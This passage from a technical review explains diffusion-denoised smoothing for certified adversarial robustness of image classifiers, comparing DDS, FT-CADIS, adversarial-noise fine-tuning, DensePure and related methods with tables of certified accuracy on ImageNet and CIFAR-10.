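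α_t = 1/(1 + 4σ²).

The three standard noise levels then correspond to round values of α. The last column gives the approximate timestep out of 1,000 under the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

| σ, colours from 0 to 1 | Noise, colours from −1 to 1 | α | Weight of the image, √α | Weight of the noise, √(1−α) | Timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 260 |
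| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 400 |

For example, a colour value of 0.8 is 0.6 on the diffusion model's scale. If σ = 0.5 and the random draw for this value is 0.7 standard deviations, the noisy value is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. This is multiplied by √0.5, so the model receives 0.92. If the model predicts the noise as 0.6 instead of 0.7, its estimate of the clean value is (0.92 − 0.71 × 0.6)/0.71, or 0.7. On the scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.85, which reduces the error from 0.35 to 0.05.

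The certificate must also account for the change of scale, so Carlini and colleagues calculate the radius on the scale from −1 to 1 and divide it by two. Forgetting this division would double the claimed radius and invalidate the certificate. Choosing the wrong timestep is less serious, because it only makes the denoising worse, and the vote count reflects that.

Finding t is easy for any schedule, because α_t always falls as t rises, so a program can search for the t that gives the required value. For some schedules, t can be calculated directly. In the cosine schedule of Nichol and Dhariwal, who built the diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the ratio (1−α_t)/α_t is very nearly tan²(πt/2T), where T is the total number of steps. The right timestep is then about (2T/π)·arctan(2σ), which puts σ = 0.5 halfway through the schedule.

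Carlini and colleagues call the diffusion model only once, as in Lee's one-step version. They found that the standard random form of reverse diffusion needed many more calls and produced sharper images, but the classifier classified those images correctly less often.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model by Dhariwal and Nichol with 552 million parameters. The model is class-unconditional, meaning it is not told what an image shows. The classifier was BEiT-Large, a vision Transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of small patches) with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean photographs. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. With 1,000 images, the percentages have a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The table gives certified accuracy at each noise level. Radius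 0 includes every image that the system labels correctly with a certificate of any size.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

At σ = 0.25, adding and removing the noise lowers accuracy by about six points, from 88.6% to 82.8%. Requiring a certified radius of 0.5 lowers it by another twelve points, to 71.1%. On the images lost in this second step, the correct label is the most common prediction across the 10,000 noisy copies, but its share is below the roughly 98% that this radius requires at this noise level. Most of the loss at radius 0.5 thus comes from occasional disagreements among the copies of images that the system recognises.

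The results for larger radii show how much harder it is to classify images under heavy noise. A radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 are both three times the noise level, so in both cases at most three of the 10,000 copies may get a different label. The share of images that meet this standard with the correct label falls from 38.1% at σ = 0.5 to 13.1% at σ = 1.0.

The next table sets the best DDS result at each radius against earlier work, using the figures that Carlini and colleagues collected.

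| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, trained denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Lee, score network | 41 | 24 | 11 | – | – |
| Best earlier system of any kind | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues, DDS | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The best earlier systems all used classifiers trained specially for noisy images. At radius 0.5, MACER, which trains a classifier to maximise its certified radius directly, tied for first with Boosting, which averages the outputs of several noise-trained networks. Boosting also led at 1.0, and DRT, another ensemble method, led from 1.5 upwards.

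DDS beat them by 14 points at radius 0.5 and by almost 10 at 1.0. Its clean accuracy was also much higher, at 82.8% for the system that leads at 0.5, against 68% for MACER. Carlini and colleagues write in the text of their paper that DDS leads up to radius 2.0 and trails by seven points at 3.0. In their table, however, DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, by margins within sampling error, and ahead by 10.3 points at 3.0. In their abstract, they give a 30-point gain over denoised smoothing, which matches the gap to Lee's 41%. The gain over the 33% of Salman and colleagues is 38 points.

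Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reran the method in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, using the same diffusion model and a BEiT-Large classifier on 250 images. Their paper shares an author with the original. At σ = 1.0 they certified 62.0% of images at radius 0, close to the 60.0% reported in 2022. They also tried more noise, which requires no new denoiser because the diffusion model covers all noise levels. The share of images certified fell to 38.4% at σ = 1.5 and 26.8% at σ = 2.0. The smoothed classifier still had a clean accuracy of 46.8% at σ = 2.0, so on many images the correct label won the vote by too small a margin to be certified.

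Carlini and colleagues suspect that DDS falls behind under heavy noise because the diffusion model "hallucinates" features of a different class, which mislead the classifier. Blur from squared-error training is probably another reason. A classifier trained on noisy images needs no intermediate picture and can learn directly which label is most likely.

### Training on one noise level or many

DDS uses the diffusion model only as a denoiser at one fixed noise level, the same task for which Salman and colleagues had trained their networks. To find out why the diffusion model performs better, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise used in training. They denoised test images with each model in one step and measured how often an off-the-shelf vision Transformer labelled the results correctly. The table gives this accuracy in per cent.

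| Noise during training | Test at σ = 0.25 | Test at σ = 0.5 | Test at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| All levels from 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| All levels from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full range of a standard diffusion model | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

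A model trained on a single noise level is almost useless at any other level, even a lower one. The model trained at σ = 0.5 is only 14.5% accurate on images with half as much noise, compared with 10% for random guessing.

More surprisingly, each specialist also does worse at its own level than every model trained on a broader set of levels that included it. At σ = 0.5, training on that level alone gives 60.1%, adding the levels 0.25 and 1.0 gives 68.1%, and the full range gives 72.3%. Lighter noise seems to account for much of the benefit. At σ = 0.25, a model trained on everything from 0 to 0.25 scores 84.5%, 5.5 points above the specialist and one point below the full range. Training on very heavy noise adds little, and at σ = 1.0 the model trained on levels from 0 to 1.0 does slightly better than the standard one.

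These figures measure accuracy on single denoised images, but a certificate also depends on how consistently the classifier labels the copies of one image. Lee had already made the comparison using certified accuracy, and score networks trained on many noise levels at once also beat those trained on one level.

All seven networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment share a design, so the experiment isolates the effect of the training noise. It doesn't measure how much the larger size of modern diffusion models contributed on ImageNet, where Salman and colleagues used a small DnCNN.

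### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues changed both the denoiser and the classifier, replacing a small denoiser with a large diffusion model and a ResNet-50 with BEiT-Large. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested each large model without the other. They ran DDS with an ordinary ResNet-50, and they fine-tuned a BEiT-Large on noisy images so that it could work without a denoiser. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the best noise level for each radius.

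| Classifier | How it copes with noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Training on noise | 66.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50 | One-step diffusion | 67.4 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| BEiT-Large | Training on noise | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| BEiT-Large | One-step diffusion | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

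With the same classifier, using the diffusion model and training on noise give nearly equal results. At radius 0.5 they differ by less than one point with either classifier. At 1.0 the diffusion model is four points behind with the ResNet-50 and 2.5 points ahead with BEiT. At 2.0 and 3.0 training on noise is ahead with both classifiers.

Most of the 14-point lead over earlier work at radius 0.5 therefore comes from BEiT. A noise-trained BEiT without a denoiser would have beaten the earlier record of 57.0% by 13 points. With a ResNet-50, DDS reaches 49.0%, well below the 57.0% that MACER and Boosting reach with the same architecture.

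The comparison for BEiT is inexact. Zhang, Chen and colleagues certified 500 images, so the standard error is about two points, and they copied the diffusion results from Carlini and colleagues, who used a different sample. They also ran their noise-trained BEiT on 224 by 224 pixel images, while the BEiT in the diffusion system took 512 by 512. Higher resolution usually helps a classifier, so the setup probably favours the diffusion system a little. The ResNet-50 rows do not have this problem and show the same near-tie at radius 0.5.

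The diffusion model still made a large difference to frozen classifiers. For a frozen ResNet-50 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 33% with the denoiser of Salman and colleagues to 41% with Lee's and 49% with the diffusion model. Replacing the ResNet-50 with BEiT added another 22 points, so by this count the denoiser contributed 16 of the 38 points gained since 2020. At radius 1.5, the denoiser and the classifier contributed about 16 points each.

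These contributions are not independent, however. A better classifier had barely helped with the 2020 denoiser, but the diffusion model preserved enough detail for classifier quality to matter again. With the diffusion model, frozen classifiers performed about as well as classifiers trained on noise, and anyone can now attach it to the best classifier available.

### The classifier's extra training data

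The BEiT model in the DDS experiments, which has an accuracy of 88.6%, was trained on more than the 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs that the competing methods used. BEiT first trains without labels, by predicting a compressed code for the hidden patches of an image, and then trains on labelled images to classify. *BEiT* (2021) reports 86.3% accuracy for the large model when both stages use only the standard ImageNet images, and also describes training on ImageNet-22K, a collection of 14 million labelled images.

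Carlini and colleagues mark this in their results tables and examined its effect on CIFAR-10. They paired one diffusion model with two off-the-shelf classifiers, a vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22K (also called ImageNet-21k) and a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. The table also includes the strongest earlier results from classifiers trained on noisy images. All values are percentages.

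| System on CIFAR-10 | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS with vision Transformer | Yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| DDS with Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| SmoothAdv, adversarial training on noisy images | Yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Best earlier result at each radius | No | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |

On CIFAR-10 without extra data, DDS is about level with the best earlier method at radius 0.25 and behind it at the other radii. When both use extra data, DDS leads by about two points at 0.25, ties at 0.5 and trails by more than six points at 0.75 and 1.0. An off-the-shelf system could therefore match specialised training on this dataset only for small perturbations.

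The two classifiers differ by 2.7 points in accuracy on clean images (97.9% and 95.2%) but by five to seven points in certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the Transformer coping better with denoised images, which are slightly unnatural. The extra data may be the cause, but the Transformer is also more than twice the size of the Wide-ResNet and has a different design, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

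### What "for free" means

In the title of the 2022 paper *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, "free" means that a user who already has a classifier and a suitable diffusion model can get certificates at any noise level without further training. Researchers build better diffusion models to generate pictures and better classifiers to recognise them, and either improvement can also lead to better certificates.

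Running the system takes a lot of compute. Each of the 10,000 copies of an image must pass through two networks with a combined 857 million parameters, whereas a BEiT trained on noisy images would need only its own 305 million. Davis Blalock (2022), reviewing the paper in a newsletter on machine-learning research, noted that using 552 million extra parameters for a larger classifier might have raised its ordinary accuracy further.

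Accuracy also fell from 88.6% to 71.1%, which Blalock called "a huge drop". Blalock also considered the radius of 0.5 tiny, since an all-white image has a length of about 388 on the same scale, but still called the result "a pretty big deal" because the guarantee covers the worst case and the method is simple enough for anyone to use. Three years later, Shpilevskiy and colleagues still wrote that randomized smoothing could certify only against small attacks and reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

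Blalock also predicted that diffusion models with billions of parameters would shrink the loss of accuracy, perhaps to almost nothing. A larger denoiser may well help, but it cannot recover detail that the noise has erased. Zhang, Chen and colleagues later raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 77.2% by changing the classification step that follows the denoiser, using a public diffusion model from the same source.

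Using an off-the-shelf diffusion model also requires that someone has already trained a suitable one. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, researchers had already released models trained on the same kind of images that the classifier handles. Someone who wants to protect a classifier of X-rays or satellite pictures may have to train a large diffusion model first, which is a bigger job than training the denoisers of 2020. The 2022 evidence is also limited to classification, as *Beyond Classification* (2025) points out before testing the method on other visual tasks.

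Because neither network is retrained, neither adapts to the other. The classifier was trained on photographs but receives the diffusion model's estimates of photographs, which are smoother and contain occasional errors. The title of a 2025 paper, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, refers to this mismatch. Carlini and colleagues had already found on CIFAR-10 that a little fine-tuning of the classifier on denoised images improved the certificates, though the resulting system was no longer strictly off-the-shelf.

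## Fine-tuning the denoiser and the classifier to fit each other

Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser to suit a frozen classifier. When the denoiser is a diffusion model with hundreds of millions of parameters, it usually takes less compute to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images than to fine-tune the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in 2022, and two later methods refined it. All three improved the certificates, but they require changing the classifier's weights.

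### How denoised images differ from clean ones

After one-shot denoising, the difference between the estimate and the original image is the error in the predicted noise, multiplied by the noise level:

denoised image = x + σ·(noise − predicted noise).

Substituting the diffusion model's mixing formula into its formula for the clean image shows that the error in the clean image is σ times the error in the noise prediction. At σ = 0.5, a noise prediction that is off by 0.1 leaves an error of 0.05 in a colour value, or about 13 steps out of 255.

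In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Ali Hedayatnia and colleagues at the University of Tehran use this equation to argue that errors in the noise estimate cause a covariate shift, in which a classifier's inputs follow a different distribution from its training data while the correct labels stay the same. They added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, denoised them and measured how far the results were from the originals, using ℓ2 distance and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. Both distances grew with σ.

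The equation holds for any denoiser, so it does not show that diffusion models are worse than others. Some of the error is unavoidable, because no denoiser can recover detail that the noise has erased. A better diffusion model would only reduce the mismatch, which is a good reason to adapt the classifier as well.

### Fine-tuning on all denoised images

Carlini and colleagues used the simplest procedure. They took labelled training images, added noise, denoised them in one step and trained the classifier to return the original labels. The loss is

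L_CE = average of CE(F(D(x + noise)), y).

Salman and colleagues had tried the same loss for training a denoiser. Here, training updates the weights of the classifier F and keeps the denoiser D fixed. The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at the best noise level for each radius.

| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, off-the-shelf | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
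| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision Transformer, off-the-shelf | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

After fine-tuning, the Wide-ResNet matched the untuned Transformer at radii 0.25 and 0.5 and beat it at the larger radii, even though the Transformer is larger and was trained on more data. Fine-tuning improved the Transformer by only about three points. Much of the Transformer's original advantage therefore seems to have come from handling denoised images better, which the smaller network could learn to do with a little training. These figures cover all 10,000 test images, so their standard error is about half a point.

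The gains were largest under heavy noise. At σ = 1.0, the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 13.6% to 29.9%. Clean accuracy also improved, from 83.8% to 85.9% at σ = 0.25. Using no data beyond CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet beat the best earlier results from noise-trained classifiers at radii 0.25 and 0.5, but was about three percentage points behind them at 0.75 and 1.0.

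Hedayatnia and colleagues explain why training on individual copies should help the smoothed classifier. Suppose F gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one denoised copy and 0.1 on another. The average of the two losses is 1.20, while the loss for the averaged probability of 0.5 is 0.69. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is never smaller than the loss for the averaged probability, so reducing L_CE lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. The argument is only approximate for certification, because the vote counts labels instead of averaging probabilities.

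This method needs labelled images and access to the classifier's weights, so a customer who can only query a commercial classifier can't use it. Carlini and colleagues say fine-tuning takes negligible compute compared with training the two networks.

### Leaving out images that lost their content

A classifier can learn to recognise denoised images that are only blurred, but some denoised images no longer show the original subject. If the denoiser turns a photograph of a dog into an image that looks like a cat, L_CE trains the classifier to call a cat a dog. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) call such images hallucinated in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. Their method, FT-CADIS, tries to keep these images out of the training.

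For each training image x with label y, FT-CADIS makes M noisy copies and denoises them. M is four on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. It keeps the copies that the classifier labels y and treats the rest as hallucinated. The first loss term is the cross-entropy over the kept copies:

L_SCE = (1/M)·(sum of CE(F(copy), y) over the kept copies).

For example, suppose F gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 on four copies. Their losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.51 and 2.30, so the misclassified fourth copy accounts for almost three quarters of the ordinary loss. Dropping its loss while still dividing by four cuts the average from 0.79 to 0.21, and training then concentrates on images the classifier can plausibly learn from.

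The selection is somewhat circular. A denoised image may still show a recognisable dog that the classifier misreads because it has never seen such blur, and FT-CADIS then discards an image that would have been useful. To limit this, it repeats the selection at every training step, so that copies can return as the classifier improves. If no copy passes, it keeps the one with the highest score for y. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, fixing the selection at the start reduced the average certified radius from 0.783 to 0.626. (This average runs over all test images and counts misclassified ones as zero.)

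The selection applies only to training. Certification still counts every copy, so the certificate stays valid.

The second loss term is a form of adversarial training. It applies only when the classifier labels all M copies correctly, which suggests that x survives denoising well. FT-CADIS then searches within a small ℓ2 ball around each denoised copy for the image on which F departs furthest from a target ŷ:

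L_MAdv = largest value of KL(F(altered copy), ŷ) over all M copies and all alterations up to a set length.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The target ŷ is the average of F's outputs over the M copies. The search uses four gradient steps per copy on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Because the search alters images after denoising, it does not have to backpropagate through the diffusion model.

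The full loss is L_SCE + λ·L_MAdv, where λ weights the second term. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0.5 to 8 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 22.8% to 28.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 68.6%.

Jang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The next table gives their results at σ = 1.0 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with certified accuracy in per cent.

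| Training loss | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_CE alone | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 0.633 |
| FT-CADIS without selection in the first term | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 | 0.726 |
| FT-CADIS with the second term on every image | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0.374 |
| Full FT-CADIS | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 | 0.784 |

Adversarial training accounts for more of the improvement than the selection in the first term, but it works only with the rule about which images to use. Without that rule, accuracy falls to about 10% at every radius, no better than guessing. At this noise level, the full method gives larger radii than L_CE but is six points less accurate at radius 0.

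On the full CIFAR-10 test set, FT-CADIS reached certified accuracies of 80.3%, 68.4%, 54.5% and 39.9% at the four radii from 0.25 to 1.0. These are one to six points higher than the results of the fine-tuned Transformer of Carlini and colleagues, which used the same type of classifier, diffusion model and number of noisy copies (100,000). At radius 1.0, FT-CADIS only ties with the best noise-trained classifier, and at 1.5 it trails by about six points.

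### Updating one per cent of the weights

On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues updated all 86 million parameters of the Transformer. On ImageNet they used LoRA, a technique first developed for language models, which leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product B·A of two long, thin matrices. In this Transformer, W is 768 by 768 and has about 590,000 entries, while B and A together have 6,144.

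FT-CADIS adds such corrections to two matrices in each of the network's 12 layers and retrains the final classification layer. About 0.9 million of the 87 million parameters are trainable, and roughly 770,000 of those belong to the final layer. The average certified radius at σ = 0.5 was 1.001, compared with 1.013 when Jang and colleagues updated the whole network.

Fine-tuning keeps only some of the advantages of a frozen classifier. A provider can use the original network for ordinary requests and add the small set of new weights when a customer wants a certificate. However, the training uses labelled ImageNet photographs, needs a separate run for each noise level and requires access to the model's internals. One ImageNet run took about 51 hours on four GPUs. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly apply to commercial services that hide their classifiers.

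The ImageNet certificates improved most at larger radii. FT-CADIS certified 71.9% of images at radius 0.5, about the same as the 71.1% Carlini and colleagues obtained with BEiT-Large, a classifier more than three times the size. At radius 2.0, FT-CADIS certified 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for the earlier system. At σ = 0.5, both systems certified 77% at radius 0, but FT-CADIS led by six percentage points at radius 1.0 and eight at 1.5. It therefore recognised about as many images and labelled their noisy copies more consistently.

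It is harder to say how much of this comes from fine-tuning, because the smaller classifier had first trained on two billion image-caption pairs and the main results do not include an untuned version of it.

### Training against the worst noise

Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on random noise prepares the classifier for typical denoising errors but not for the most harmful ones. Their objective looks for noise that makes the denoised image as hard as possible to classify:

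minimise the average of max over noise of CE(F(D(x + σ·noise)), y).

The maximum cannot range over all possible noise, since some noise would turn any photograph into a different one. The method therefore searches near a random draw:

1. Draw Gaussian noise, add it to the training image, denoise the result and calculate the classifier's loss.
2. Calculate how the loss would change with each noise value, passing derivatives back through the classifier and the diffusion model.
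3. Move every noise value by a fixed amount η in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Denoise the image again with the altered noise and train the classifier to give it the correct label.

Steps 1 to 3 can be repeated, with an optional limit on the total change. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran them once on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to save time, with η = 0.1 and 0.05 standard deviations. The diffusion model stays frozen. As in FT-CADIS, the classifier needs labelled images and a separate fine-tuning run for each noise level. This method has no equivalent of LoRA's small set of added weights.

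The change may look small, but on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 it has an ℓ2 length of about 2.8, well above the largest radius that 10,000 copies could certify at that level. Changing the noise by Δ also has exactly the same effect as changing the image, because

x + σ·(noise + Δ) = (x + σΔ) + σ·noise.

The method is therefore ordinary adversarial training on noisy images that also uses a diffusion model, similar to SmoothAdv. A simpler explanation of why it would enlarge certified radii is that it teaches the classifier to keep its answer when an attacker perturbs the image. Hedayatnia and colleagues did not run an experiment that separates this effect from robustness to errors in the noise estimate.

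On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the classifier was LeNet, a small convolutional network. Certified accuracy at radius 1.25 was 89.0% without fine-tuning, 89.8% with fine-tuning on random noise and 92.0% with the best adversarial version, which used two search steps. The 2.2-point gain over random noise amounts to 11 of the 500 test images. At radii up to 0.75, classifiers trained directly on noise still had certified accuracy several points higher.

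The gains on CIFAR-10 were larger. With a ResNet-110 and the best noise level for each radius, the adversarial method and random-noise fine-tuning both scored 69.6% at radius 0.25. The adversarial method led 62.8% to 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% to 42.8% at radius 1.0. These results also come from 500 images, so their standard error is about two points.

For ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a version of BEiT with 87 million parameters. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. All the systems use the same diffusion model and 10,000 noisy copies per image. Each figure is the best over the noise levels tested.

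| System on ImageNet | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, BEiT-Large, no fine-tuning | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Jang and colleagues, FT-CADIS | 1,000 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 100 | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, random noise | 100 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, adversarial noise | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

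Fine-tuning on random noise brings much of the improvement, and nearly all of it at radius 2.0. The test set has only 100 images, so the adversarial method's lead over random-noise fine-tuning is between one and seven images.

### Which method certifies more

The adversarial method has the highest figure at every radius in the ImageNet table, but the results do not establish that it is better than FT-CADIS. Three of the four differences are one to four points, less than the standard error of about five points for 100 images, and the ten-point difference at radius 1.5 is slightly less than two standard errors. The two classifiers are the same size but were trained differently, and Hedayatnia and colleagues did not test FT-CADIS themselves.

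Their average certified radii don't settle the matter either. They report 1.367 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, compared with 1.001 for FT-CADIS. But their averages are consistent with their certified accuracies only if they exclude misclassified images, which Jang and colleagues count as zero. Counting those images as zero would lower 1.367 to about 1.08, because 79% of images are classified correctly.

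Both groups also tested a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, which comes closer to a matched comparison. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning of the ResNet-110 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, none | 75.0 | 50.2 | 30.9 | 15.6 |
| Jang and colleagues, FT-CADIS | 68.8 | 53.9 | 38.3 | 23.4 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, none | 62.0 | 39.8 | 23.0 | 9.0 |
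| Hedayatnia and colleagues, random noise | 72.8 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 26.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, adversarial noise | 75.2 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 32.0 |

The adversarial method is again ahead, this time by more than sampling error. But the two networks differ by 13 points at radius 0 even before fine-tuning, although they have the same design and use the same diffusion model. In the Tehran experiments, even plain fine-tuning on random noise beats FT-CADIS at radii of 0.5 and above. Differences in the starting weights or the training set-up must therefore explain some of the gap, and nobody has yet compared the two objectives from the same starting point.

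The best-supported comparison is between FT-CADIS and plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, with the same type of Transformer, the same number of noisy copies and the full test set. FT-CADIS does better at every radius from 0.25 to 1.0.

Systems with a diffusion model also remained more accurate than at least one newer approach. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than the other leading methods in its comparison, except those that use diffusion models. Its method runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones.

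### Adapting the system around a frozen network

Another way to deal with the mismatch is to train small networks on either side of the frozen one. Xia, Ding and colleagues do this in *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) for image encoders, which turn an image into features, a list of numbers that other models use. They put a small denoiser before the encoder and a second small network after it to correct the features of the denoised image. The training needs no labels, because it compares the features of noisy images with those of the clean originals.

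Their certificate covers the features directly. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let s be the average similarity between the features of the clean image x and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + s)/2. If an attacker changes x by at most ε, the averaged features of the attacked image have a similarity to the clean features of at least

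2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than ε/σ. With s = 0.9 and a perturbation half as long as σ, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.75. When the perturbation is as long as σ, it falls to 0.48. The two added networks raise s, so they strengthen the guarantee without changing any of the encoder's weights. Xia and colleagues also show how to turn this bound into a certificate for a predicted label when the classifier chooses labels by cosine similarity.

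This approach keeps the original network fully frozen, but it requires access to the encoder's features, so it would not work with a commercial service that returns only labels.

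## Repeated denoising and voting: DensePure and DiffSmooth

A system can also compensate for flaws in denoised images by doing more computation on each noisy copy. DensePure denoises each copy 40 times, with different random choices each time, and takes a vote among the resulting labels. DiffSmooth denoises each copy once, makes several versions of the result by adding a little fresh noise, and averages the classifier's outputs. Both methods address a problem from the 2022 experiments, in which a classifier did not always label the sharpest denoised images correctly.

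### Why sharper images can be harder to classify

Carlini and colleagues had found that off-the-shelf classifiers classify blurred one-shot estimates more accurately than the sharper images from full reverse diffusion. In their examples at σ = 1.0, the full process could add detail that changed what the picture showed.

Their explanation is that the first call to the diffusion model already has all the information the noisy image contains about the original. Every later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. The model also has to select one way to fill in the missing detail, so it does part of the classification.

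They then tried a sampler by Karras and colleagues that takes many steps without adding fresh noise, so the same noisy image always gives the same result. It used 18 steps and 35 calls to the diffusion model for each CIFAR-10 image. The table shows the percentage of single denoised images that each of two off-the-shelf classifiers labelled correctly, which is not the same as certified accuracy.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
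|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One-shot | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | Deterministic, many steps | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| Vision Transformer | One-shot | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| Vision Transformer | Deterministic, many steps | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

At σ = 1.0, the sharper images improve the Wide-ResNet by 18 points and the Transformer by only three, which leaves the two classifiers level. The one-shot images must therefore have contained most of the information the Wide-ResNet needed, but in a form too blurred for it to use.

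*Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example that makes the difference between these methods easy to calculate. The only two clean images are the single numbers 1 and −1, which are equally common. If adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces 0.5, then by Bayes' rule the original was 1 with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

- One-shot denoising returns the average, 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, which is neither image.
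- Full reverse diffusion returns 1 in 73% of runs and −1 in the other 27%.
- The deterministic sampler always returns 1, because it moves every positive value to 1 and every negative value to −1.

Always choosing the more likely image is right 73% of the time here. A single run of random reverse diffusion matches the original with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%. The one-shot value of 0.46 still indicates the more likely image, since it is closer to 1 than to −1, but the classifier was trained only on the values 1 and −1.

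In this example, repeating the run and taking a majority vote can reduce the effect of the randomness. If 40 runs all start from 0.5, the probability that most of them end at 1 is more than 99%.

### The DensePure algorithm

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, apply this remedy to images. Both the diffusion model and the classifier stay exactly as published. For each noisy copy of an image, DensePure takes these steps:

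1. Find the timestep that matches the noise level and rescale the copy, as in DDS.
2. Run reverse diffusion from that timestep down to a clean image. To save time, take ten large steps spread evenly over the timesteps instead of visiting every one.
3. Classify the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the same noisy copy with new random choices, until there are 40 labels.
5. Keep only the most common of the 40 labels.

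The usual certification procedure then counts these labels over all the noisy copies, 10,000 for an ImageNet image and 100,000 for a CIFAR-10 image. The system therefore votes twice, first over the 40 reconstructions of each noisy copy and then over the copies. The first vote would be pointless with one-shot denoising, because all 40 reconstructions would be identical. Each noisy copy requires 400 calls to the diffusion model, compared with one call for one-shot denoising.

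### What the theory behind DensePure proves

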